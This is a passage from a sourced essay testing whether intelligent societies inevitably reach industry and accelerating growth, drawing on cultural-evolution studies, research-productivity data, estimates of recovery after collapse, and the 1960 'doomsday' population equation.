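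So the evidence that Tasmanians forgot their hardest skills is weak. But the dispute isn't central to the thesis, because both sides agree that people as intelligent as anyone alive today lived on a large island for 10,000 years without moving towards farming or metalworking. Other islanders did lose skills they needed. When the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers visited the Torres Islands, in the north of Vanuatu, in the early 20th century, people whose ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy boats had only flimsy bamboo rafts. On the neighbouring Banks Islands, people had lost canoe-making and were slowly getting it back.

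### Counting tools across societies

A better test compares many societies at once. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten farming societies in Oceania around the time of first European contact. The number of kinds of tool ranged from 13 on Malekula, which had about 1,100 people in their data, to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool, even after Kline and Boyd allowed for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society and how likely its food supply was to fail. The effect gets weaker as populations grow, though, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only between five and six times as many kinds of tool.

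Those ten societies are a small sample from one part of the world. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues repeated the analysis with 40 farming and herding groups from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. Population size alone accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts.

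The pattern does not hold among hunter-gatherers. In 2016 Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only the two on food producers supported population size, while the six on hunter-gatherers, including one on 85 groups in western North America, did not. Among hunter-gatherers the best predictor was usually the risk of food running out, because people who face that risk make more specialised tools.

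Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that these studies counted the wrong thing. The model depends on how many people share information, and a band of a few hundred that visits and marries into its neighbours may belong to a pool of many thousands. Collard and colleagues answer that researchers estimated the farmers' numbers in the same way and still found an effect. Perhaps population size starts to matter only above about 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in their earlier study.

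Experiments have given mixed results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants, and the planes flew further over time only when each person saw one predecessor's work. People who saw more planes may have had too much to remember. Larger populations and more contact seem to help in some conditions, especially among farmers, but this does not show that any group of intelligent people will accumulate knowledge given enough time.

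### Knowing that and knowing why

Large populations with writing seldom lose as much knowledge as small ones, but their economies did not always grow steadily. In England and Sweden, income per person hardly rose between the early 14th century and the early 18th, although people had heavy ploughs, windmills and, from the 15th century, printing presses. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how growth later became steady.

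Mokyr divides useful knowledge into prescriptive knowledge, the recipes, drawings and instructions for things that work, and propositional knowledge of why they work. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains that, before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had mostly prescriptive knowledge while natural philosophers worked on propositional knowledge, and the two groups exchanged little. A craftsman who didn't know why his method worked could not easily tell how to improve it, or which projects were hopeless. People spent years trying to build perpetual-motion machines and turn other metals into gold.

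From the 16th and 17th centuries onwards, precise measurement and repeatable experiments brought practical know-how and scientific explanation together. Engineers improved the steam engine using new findings about air pressure and vacuums. Steelmakers did better once they understood that oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. Each improvement gave scientists something new to explain, and each explanation suggested further improvements. Knowing why a method works also helps to persuade people to use it. In the 19th century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not show that bacteria were the cause. His advice might have caught on sooner if he had been able to.

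The same idea may help explain why modern knowledge is harder to lose. Learners in Henrich's model copy a recipe and can recover from mistakes only by luck, but someone who understands the recipe can often see which step went wrong.

Mokyr thinks growth also needed skilled artisans who could turn designs into working products, and a society that let new methods displace old ones. Britain had both first. The other half of the prize went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who modelled this displacement in 1992. In their model, a firm that invents a better product earns monopoly profits until a rival improves on it. Firms fund research in the hope of gaining such a monopoly, and successful research ends the previous one. In the United States, more than a tenth of firms close each year and about as many open. This turnover has produced growth of nearly 2% a year, which doubles incomes in about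 35 years.

The prize committee warned that stagnation has been normal for most of history, and that growth could stop again if a few companies dominate their markets, governments restrict academic freedom, or groups that stand to lose can block change. This warning fits badly with the claim that intelligence inevitably leads to a singularity and post-scarcity. Another intelligent species might fail to meet any of the conditions on Mokyr's list.

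### No ceiling, but a rising price

If a society does meet them, there is no limit to what its people can learn, according to the physicist David Deutsch in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He reasons that any physical change is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If a change were impossible although no law forbade it, its impossibility would be a regularity of nature, and so a law. People can create the knowledge because they can guess at explanations and criticise them, and each problem they solve leads to new and better problems.

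Deutsch's argument is about what is possible. He thinks most past societies were static because they discouraged the criticism that produces new ideas, and he regards the Enlightenment as a rare exception that people could still undo.

Even if there is no limit to what people can discover, progress could still be slow. If the first discovery in a field took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, people would have made only nine discoveries after 1,000 years.

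Progress in research seems to require more and more effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. In its best example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years for about half a century, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the productivity of each has halved about every ten years.

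"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity was falling in every industry, product and group of firms it examined. Steady growth can therefore hide rising research spending, and it continues only while someone funds it. If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1970s level, the 35% annual growth in chip density would have dwindled long ago.

The economist Benjamin Jones offered a reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need to work in teams. In a large set of patent data, he found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age, specialising more and working in larger teams. In another study, he found that Nobel laureates and great inventors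 made their main breakthroughs about six years later in life at the end of the 20th century than at the start.

Specialisation also has a drawback related to Henrich's problem. In the model in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, dividing people into specialised guilds can let a population know more in total, but it also makes that knowledge more likely to be lost, because fewer people hold each piece.

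Some researchers dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now get more patents for each unit of research than they used to, but that the growth not explained by patenting has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Both seriously challenge the usual explanation, although firms can also get more patents by patenting smaller ideas. Neither helps the thesis much, because either way a given amount of research produces less growth.

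The short post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues more hopefully that people also get better at finding ideas, with more researchers and better methods. Growth has sped up over the long run, so these improvements have generally outpaced the difficulty. This is right about the past. Many of the extra researchers came from larger populations (the idea behind Michael Kremer's model of population growth), and others from rising school enrolment. Neither source can keep growing for ever with a human workforce.

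AI systems might take over research. A human scientist needs more than twenty years of upbringing and study, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once an AI system has learned a field, its owner can make as many exact copies as there are chips to run them, so in Henrich's terms α is zero. That would ease both the burden of knowledge and the shortage of researchers, and the prize committee thought that AI could strengthen the exchange between knowing that something works and knowing why. How much progress would follow depends on the returns to AI research, which a later section takes up. But AI can do this only for a society that already has it, and building it first required an 18-fold increase in human chip researchers.

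## Whether a society starting from nothing would return to this point

The third step of the thesis is industrialisation, whether for the first time or after a collapse. A society starting from nothing would have to move from foraging to farming, then to industry, then to computers. Farming began independently in many places, but an industrial revolution has begun only once, in Britain, and people have built computers only within the world economy that grew out of it.

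The difficulty also depends on what the survivors keep. After a pandemic that killed 99% of people, the libraries, engines and scrap metal would still be there, and some survivors would remember how things worked. But if recovery took thousands of years, their descendants might have only stone tools and the intelligence they were born with. Most research on recovery concerns people who still have the books, but the claim that any intelligent species ends up where we are also has to hold for people who start with nothing.

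### From foraging to farming

People in the Near East were growing wheat and barley by about 11,000 years ago. People in China domesticated rice and millet, and people in Mexico domesticated squash and later maize. Farming also began separately in the Andes, New Guinea and eastern North America. The peoples of the Americas had lost contact with the Old World before anyone farmed, so they can't have got the idea from there. Farming is therefore a much better example of convergence than the telephone.

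But all of this happened within about 12,000 years, in a species that is about 300,000 years old. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse for the Forethought Foundation, reports that the leading explanation for the delay is that the climate was too cold and changeable for people to rely on crops until the last ice age ended. She expects that in a stable climate people would be farming again within years. That is plausible for survivors who have seeds and know how to grow them, but people who had forgotten would probably take far longer. Florian Jehn, who writes about societal collapse, cites a review in which the archaeologist Melinda Zeder found that people in the Near East took about 2,000 years to get from their first attempts at cultivation to established agriculture.

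Climate can't be the whole explanation either. The previous warm period began about 130,000 years ago and lasted more than 10,000 years, but archaeologists have found no sign of farming from it. Perhaps there were too few people, or they had not yet developed the necessary skills. Jehn is unsure about this step for a similar reason. He argues that if people can go from foraging to early civilisation in a couple of thousand years, the chance of their starting must have been fairly low, or they would have done it sooner. He allows that the chance could be much higher if the climate held them back.

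### From farming to industry

Once people farm, cities and states seem to follow fairly often. Jehn relies here on Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer, who in 2024 traced the complexity of societies in 23 regional histories and found that it typically rose along an S-shaped curve over about 2,500 years. This rise happened independently in China, Europe and the Americas. The economist Brad DeLong thinks it was likely that people would take up farming, and that societies would develop from Sumer to something like the 16th-century Ottoman Empire, but he doubts that anything further had to follow.

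The philosopher Karim Jebari has the same doubt. In the talk that MichaelA describes, he argues that we have reason to expect survivors to farm again, because farming began independently in many places, but little reason to expect them to industrialise, because industry began only once. China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients of an industrial revolution, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but neither had one. Jebari concludes that Britain's owed more to luck than people think.

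MichaelA replies that industry spread too quickly for anyone else to invent it, and some arithmetic supports him. Suppose four other regions were as ready as Britain in 1760, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of industrialising independently. The chance that at least one would have done so in the century or so before British methods arrived was about 4%. Even at 1 in 1,000 per year, it was only about 33%. A single origin is roughly what we should expect whether industrialisation was bound to happen eventually or was a fluke, so it is poor evidence for either view.

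A commenter on the same post points out that people took hundreds of thousands of years to start farming and only about 10,000 more to industrialise, so industry may be the easier step. MichaelA suggests counting people instead of years, because more people have more ideas. The Population Reference Bureau roughly estimates that about 9 billion people were born before farming and nearly 90 billion between then and 1750. By that count, industry took about ten times as many people as farming did.

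### Whether Rome or China came close

If other societies nearly industrialised, a restarted one would probably get several chances. Rodriguez describes two possible cases, Rome and Song China. Between the first century BCE and the first century CE, Rome had a growing population, rising coal production, wide trade, property rights and strong demand for consumer goods. Northern Song China (960 to 1127) had movable type, blast furnaces, the magnetic compass, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried hundreds of tons. The historian Eric Jones has argued that this was the start of an industrial revolution, which stalled in the 13th century as the Song dynasty fell.

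The impressive figures for Song China mostly measure population. Registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. As a check, historians use the government's salt sales, which grew by about 1% a year between 995 and 1078. People eat much the same amount of salt whether they are rich or poor, so salt sales are a good check on population but can't show that anyone was getting richer. Rodriguez reports that farm output grew faster than population, which is better evidence of rising wealth. Still, neither the Romans nor the Chinese had an engine that turned heat into useful work on an industrial scale, and knowing that industrialization came later elsewhere makes it easy to think that any prosperous period came close to it.

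### Why Britain

Historians do not agree on why it happened in Britain, and the rival explanations have different consequences for a restart.

Some think a large enough market of people who could afford to buy goods was enough for a society to industrialise. If so, Rome and Song China could have industrialised but were unlucky, and a society starting again would probably industrialise eventually.

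Others stress natural resources and empire. A commenter on MichaelA's post notes that the American colonies produced more than 80% of the world's silver in the three centuries before the Industrial Revolution, though he isn't sure whether colonial wealth was necessary for industrialization or only sped it up. A restarted society might have no such colonies.

A more specific explanation is that Britain had cheap coal and expensive workers. Suppose an engine does the work of ten labourers. If each labourer costs 12 pence a day and the engine's fuel costs 60, the owner saves 60 pence a day. If each labourer costs 6 pence and the fuel costs 100, the same engine loses 40 pence a day, and nobody has a reason to build or improve it. Early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, where they pumped out water and fuel was almost free. On this view, a society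 needs prices that favour engines as well as the knowledge to build them.

Some trace Britain's high wages to the Black Death, which killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans in the 14th century and left the survivors with more land and goods each. Rodriguez reports two objections. The economist Gregory Clark found that the gains disappeared within a century, and Carl Frey points out that other European countries had the same plague. Frey's own explanation is that the British government backed the factory owners against the workers whom machines displaced, while the French government backed the workers.

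Another explanation attributes industrialization to culture, particularly a scientific attitude and a respect for enterprise. Joel Mokyr's account, for example, emphasizes practical and theoretical knowledge coming together. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, a review of this literature, Voth hopes that ancient DNA and computer analysis of old texts and images will allow more rigorous tests, so economists have evidently not settled the question.

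To be cautious, Rodriguez assumes that Britain needed an unusual combination of all these things. She points out that we still don't know how rare that combination is. It might turn up every few thousand years, or we might have been extremely lucky.

### How long it might take, and the odds

Rodriguez nevertheless tried to quantify the prospects for recovery. She drafted her estimates between October 2019 and April 2020. When she published them more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and said she had come to think technological stagnation somewhat more likely.

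Our ancestors took about 10,000 years to get from farming to industry, so she takes 10,000 years as her best guess for the average wait if history ran again. She assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that a society that hasn't yet industrialised has the same chance of doing so every year. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability that a society has still not industrialised after t years is e^(−t/10,000). About 5% of histories would industrialise within 500 years and 95% within 30,000, so her 90% range is 500 to 30,000 years.

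Her pessimistic case assumes that Britain was lucky and that only 10% of histories would industrialise as early as ours did. This implies that a society has about a 1 in 95,000 chance of industrialising each year. She estimates an average wait of 90,000 years, with a 90% range of 4,400 to 280,000 years.

These figures are for a society that has farming but no help from its predecessors. To allow for books, scrap and other remains, she multiplies the speed of recovery by several factors, which are her own guesses.

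| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover materials, less the resources already used up | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Hostility to technology after the disaster | 0.9 | 1 |
| All multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

So recovery would be about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time, which cuts the average wait to between 100 and 3,700 years in her main case and between 1,000 and 33,000 in the pessimistic one. Most of the gain comes from her estimate for institutions, which she calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be 0.5 to 9 times as fast, and at the low end it would take about twice as long as it did originally. The institutions estimate is also the hardest to believe if the survivors have gone back to foraging, because nobody would be maintaining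 property law or scientific societies.

Jehn estimates that, under favourable conditions, a society would take about 5,000 years to go from foraging to a modern economy, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That is 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialise. He counts industrialisation from about 1500, when the share of workers in farming began to fall in the countries that industrialised, so the total leaves out any time a society might spend on a pre-industrial plateau before that. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial levels is likely but anything beyond that is quite uncertain.

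The length of the wait matters because people might die out first. Let L be the yearly chance of industrialising and M the yearly chance of extinction. In any year, the chance that one or the other happens is about L + M, and the share of those cases in which industry comes first is

L / (L + M).

For M, Rodriguez uses two upper limits on the natural extinction rate from work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. The genus *Homo* has survived for so long that the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. The survival of *Homo sapiens* alone implies that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. The higher rate is close to a worst case, because at that rate our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The formula then gives these chances of recovery.

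| Average wait for industry | M = 1 in 870,000 | M = 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 3,300 years | 99.6% | 81% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 58% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 32% |
| 90,000 years | 91% | 13% |

The first, second and fourth rows match the ends of her ranges for people who still have books and materials, and they produce her main estimate of a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. The other two rows describe people who can farm but inherit nothing else.

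Her headline figure is so high because she assumes that L is positive and stays constant for ever. If people have some fixed chance of industrialising every year and almost never go extinct, they will nearly always get there, whether the wait is 100 years or 30,000. The assumption leaves out the possibility that something blocks the path altogether. If there is a chance q of that, the chance of recovery becomes

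(1 − q) × L / (L + M),

which can never be more than 1 − q. With q at 20% and L at 1 in 10,000, it is 79%, and no amount of patience raises it above 80%.

A long wait would be a bad sign. On the same numbers, if people had farmed for 50,000 years without industrialising, the chance that something was blocking them would rise from 20% to about 97%. Under a constant hazard rate, by contrast, they would be as likely to industrialise the next year as they were at the start. So the dispute is mostly about the size of q, which no one can estimate from the history of the one society that succeeded.

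### Books and ruins

David Manheim, replying to MichaelA, argues that earlier people mainly lacked the knowledge that progress was possible, and that almost any survivors would have it. People who know that flying machines once existed have a reason to look for a way to build them. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft thought this knowledge could shorten the whole recovery to about 200 years. He argued that ancient rulers preferred monuments to research, but would have paid for research if they had known it would give them cannon.

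Books would help too. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. The librarian estimated that this would mean microfilming 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the plan, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive anyway.

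Tools can save time in the same way. According to Rodriguez, people needed 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screw, but a survivor who found one could use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

But people don't always learn from what is in front of them. The Pantheon, which the Romans built of concrete, stood in the middle of Rome for centuries, yet until 1824 builders had mostly forgotten how to make the material. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology from basics, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that ordinary libraries are badly organised for this because their books describe how people do things now, and a survivor needs to know the steps that come before. He would begin with germ theory and instructions for making a lens,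 since a Roman could have built a microscope if told how.

A more serious difficulty is that books don't last long enough. Rodriguez thinks paper and microfilm could survive for centuries in dry places, but most of her estimated range for recovery time is longer than that. Even if survivors kept the books for ten generations, someone would have to copy them, and see the point of copying an account of electromagnetism in a village without electricity. Medieval monks preserved a good deal of ancient learning this way, so it can happen. If no one copied the books, a society that restarted with them would gradually lose its advantage over one that started with nothing.

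### Fuel for another industrial revolution

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since dug up much of the easiest coal. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that little easily reached oil is left, but that people could still mine plenty of coal from open pits. The US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Coal Reserves* (2025) supports this, estimating that American miners could still recover 249.4 billion short tons. About 58% of such coal needs underground mines, according to the EIA's *How much coal is left*, so roughly 105 billion tons could be mined from the surface. Britain produced about 50 million tons in 1850, and at that rate American surface coal alone would last about 2,000 years.

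That figure overstates what people with picks and shovels could mine, because the EIA counts coal that miners can recover with today's technology. Miners at the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, use enormous machines to strip away the rock above the coal. Rodriguez uses this mine as an example, but says that a surface mine needs no very advanced technology. Montana and Wyoming, which have 37% of the coal in the official American reserve base, are also far from the sea, whereas British miners could ship much of their coal by water before there were railways. Surface mines already working in the United States hold about 6 billion tons, which is a better guide to what survivors could reach quickly. That is more than a century's worth at Britain's 1850 rate.

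So a shortage of coal probably wouldn't stop a society that collapsed this century from rebuilding, but it could stop one that collapsed much later or several times. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to rebuild many times. *Climate change and longtermism* puts recoverable fossil fuels at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, compared with the 5 or even 10 trillion that some researchers assume. A smaller supply would limit warming, but it would also leave later societies less to burn.

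In 2015 Dartnell asked whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels. His answer, according to Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Electricity is the easier part. In excerpts from his essay in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels* (2015), he imagines windmills and waterwheels turning generators, and electric trains and trams for transport. Rodriguez cites researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of total energy a year, so a modern standard of living would take nearly one such windmill per person.

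Heat is harder to supply, because making iron, steel, cement, brick and glass takes very high temperatures. Mirrors that focus sunlight are easy to make, but they depend on the weather and can't easily reproduce the conditions inside a blast furnace. That leaves burning wood or charcoal. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that Brazilian companies already make a good deal of steel with charcoal from their forests.

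Replacing coal with wood would take a great deal of land. A hectare of coppice, woodland that people cut and let regrow, yields as much energy in a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal, according to a passage of Dartnell's essay on the blog Subrealism (2016). Replacing Britain's coal output of 1850 would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, or between a fifth and two-fifths of Great Britain. Replacing its 1913 output of 287 million tons would have taken more woodland than the whole country has land. Turning the wood into charcoal would lose some of its energy, so it would take even more land.

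Land would be plentiful just after a collapse, when forests had grown over the empty fields. But as the population recovered, people would need the land for food again, and wood would become scarce. This happened in Elizabethan England, where wood near the towns became expensive and people turned to coal. Dartnell therefore thinks industrialising by burning wood works only for a fairly small population. A country with a lot of forest and few people might well manage it, but it would struggle to keep growing.

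### Climate and crops

Rodriguez attributes her later pessimism mainly to climate change. Warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not come back down for hundreds of thousands of years. At her lower extinction rate, people would have about a 71% chance of surviving 300,000 years, so even an interruption that long would not necessarily prevent a return. A permanent change would be worse, since it would count towards q.

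John Halstead is more optimistic in *Climate change & longtermism* (2022). He concludes that warming above 6°C is less likely than researchers used to think, and that even extreme warming would not destroy agriculture worldwide, though it would be very costly for the poorest countries. These findings are less reassuring for foragers who would have to domesticate wild plants in a hot climate than for farmers who can move their existing crops or breed new varieties.

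Ordinary ice ages could also interrupt a restart. Warm periods like the present one have made up perhaps a fifth of the past several hundred thousand years. If people could farm and industrialise only in those periods, an average wait of 10,000 years would become about 50,000, and the formula would still give a 95% chance of recovery. Interruptions that people survive therefore matter much less than blocks.

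Lost crops are a more remote worry. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft suggests imagining a disaster that wiped out the grass family, which includes wheat, rice, maize, barley and millet. Of the early farming civilisations, only the Andean one, which had the potato, could have managed without them. Survivors of a lesser disaster might still lose particular crops. Maize can't spread its own seed because the kernels stay on the cob, so it would soon disappear without farmers. Its wild ancestor still grows in Mexico, though, and people could breed maize from it again if they had a few thousand years and a reason to try. They wouldn't need to if they found a seed bank in time.

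### From industry to computers

We have no independent evidence about the last stage, because every country that makes computers learned from the others and buys parts from them. So we can't say how often an industrial society would develop computers on its own.

A society starting from nothing would have to rebuild many technologies to make even everyday objects. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore and making the plastic himself, and according to Long Now it worked for about thirty seconds. Kevin Kelly, a Long Now board member, gives the example of a computer mouse, which consists of hundreds of technologies. Each of these needs hundreds more, and many of them depend on each other.

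Chips are a far more extreme case. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors could not skip coal and steam and go straight to solar panels, because solar cells need silicon almost as pure as microchips do, and only a society that already had plenty of energy could purify it. The most advanced chips also need lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. Each machine has around 100,000 parts, which come from suppliers in several countries.

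Such a system needs a great many customers. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion. Spread over today's 8 billion people, that is $2.50 each, but for a world of 80 million it would be $250 each, and the research behind the factory would cost extra. A smaller society could still have computers, since engineers built the first electronic ones in the 1940s from thousands of vacuum tubes, but it might stay at about that level for a very long time. This is a problem for the route without coal, because burning wood works best with a small population, while advanced chips need a huge one.

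A society could also recover most of this and still turn out differently. If Jebari is right, the second civilisation might have farms and cities like the first but never develop factories. MichaelA expects survivors who knew what they were aiming at to end up with similar technology, perhaps by another path, but is much less confident that they would have similar politics and morals. For example, if most countries had recovered under something like the Soviet system, a few market democracies might not do well among them. Manheim thinks markets and some form of democracy would probably win out again, but worries that central control might be better than competition at redeveloping technology when everyone already knows the steps.

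## Growth curves that run to infinity

The fourth step of the thesis is that growth feeds on itself, so each round of progress comes sooner than the last. Researchers have tested this by fitting curves to estimates of world population and economic output over thousands of years. Some of these curves rise so steeply that they reach infinity on a particular date. The most famous one does so on Friday 13 November 2026.

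### Why some curves reach infinity

A bank account that earns 1% a year, an example from CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, grows exponentially. The interest gets bigger every year, but the growth rate stays at 1%, so the balance doubles about every 70 years and never becomes infinite.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with size. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives an example. A world starts with 100 million people and takes 1,000 years to double its population. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this world with one that keeps doubling every 1,000 years.

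| Year | Doubling every 1,000 years | Each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 200 million | 200 million |
| 1500 | 283 million | 400 million |
| 1750 | 336 million | 800 million |
| 1875 | 367 million | 1,600 million |
| 2000 | 400 million | no finite value |

By 2000 the first population has doubled twice. The second has doubled infinitely many times, because its doubling times of 1,000, 500, 250, … years add up to 2,000 years.

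The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for whether a growth curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If a quantity N grows at a rate of f(N) per year, a small increase dN takes dN/f(N) years. The sum of these times from today's N to infinity is how long the curve takes to reach infinity. If f(N) = N, growth is exponential and the sum is infinite. If f(N) = N², the sum is 1/N, so the curve reaches infinity in 1/N years. Growth at f(N) = N log N is an intermediate case, which outgrows every exponential but still has an infinite sum.

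These formulas treat growth as smooth. Ord shows that if each round of growth takes at least some minimum time, the quantity can't reach infinity by any date, however much each round adds, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then. Human populations have such a minimum. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), demographers pointed out that the population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby.

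### The doomsday equation

They were replying to Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science* by three people from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. It starts with fruit flies in milk bottles, which multiply until they are crowded and then level off, because each extra fly makes life harder for the rest. The three argued that people might be different. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition plays better, so the growth rate should rise with numbers:

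growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The solution of this equation is

N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ

where t is the year and t₀ is the year in which population reaches infinity.

Von Foerster and colleagues then collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to have been copied from one another. The best fit was

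N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

and it typically missed the estimates by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left halves. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population.

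| Start of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.2 billion |

In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the formula's forecast would set a record for how quickly people could show it to be unreliable, but population then ran ahead of the formula for three decades. A 1987 follow-up article listed on Stuart Umpleby's website is titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), population fell behind the formula in about 1993.

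The trend ended because people began having fewer children. The growth rate peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by about half. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level and the average family to just over two children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments pushed for lower birth rates, China's most harshly, but rates also fell in countries that applied no pressure. Joel Cohen, who studies human population, said that von Foerster's picture was right just when it stopped being right, according to the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

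The fit to the distant past was also less impressive than it looked. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve to modern estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. He found that a single hyperbola fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000, and that it reaches infinity in 2030. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE and somewhat faster after that. His curve for the years up to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, so with today's estimates Elizabeth I would have been wrong by about 1,100 years.

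Yakovenko then modified his modern curve so that it peaks and then declines instead of reaching infinity. The new curve closely matches three centuries of data and has world population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. The Slovenian article gives the present population as about 8.3 billion, and the United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s. Yakovenko organised the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna, whose programme included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

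### People, ideas and the broken loop

Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how cooperation raises growth. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993. In his model, output depends on technology A, population p and land T:

output = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so as population rises, each person produces less. Kremer assumes that people who have more than they need to live on have more children, until everyone is back at subsistence. Technology therefore determines how many people there are. With α = ½, for example, a 10% improvement in technology supports 21% more people.

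He also assumes that each person has the same small chance g of a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology then improves at the rate g × p. Putting the two assumptions together gives

population growth rate = g × p / (1 − α)

which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. More people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people. Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years and, as Ord summarises the result, found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population.

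Kremer also looked at the regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. His model predicts that the largest region would develop fastest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Henrich's model of copying would predict the same order, though Henrich explains it by forgetting and Kremer by invention. Four regions are a very small sample, and they differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

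Scott Alexander uses this mechanism on Slate Star Codex to explain why the trend ended. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and so more inventors. Once people stopped turning extra income into extra children, more output no longer led to more inventors. Machines replaced the labour of the missing people but not their inventions, because "tractors can't invent things". World economic growth stopped speeding up around 1960, so Alexander calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled.

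The post ends by suggesting that hyperbolic growth could resume if people could spend money on AI systems that do research, because more output would again mean more researchers. This could happen even if the systems were not much smarter than people. Alexander calls this idea very speculative. Population data can't show whether AI could do enough of the research.

### Roodman's model

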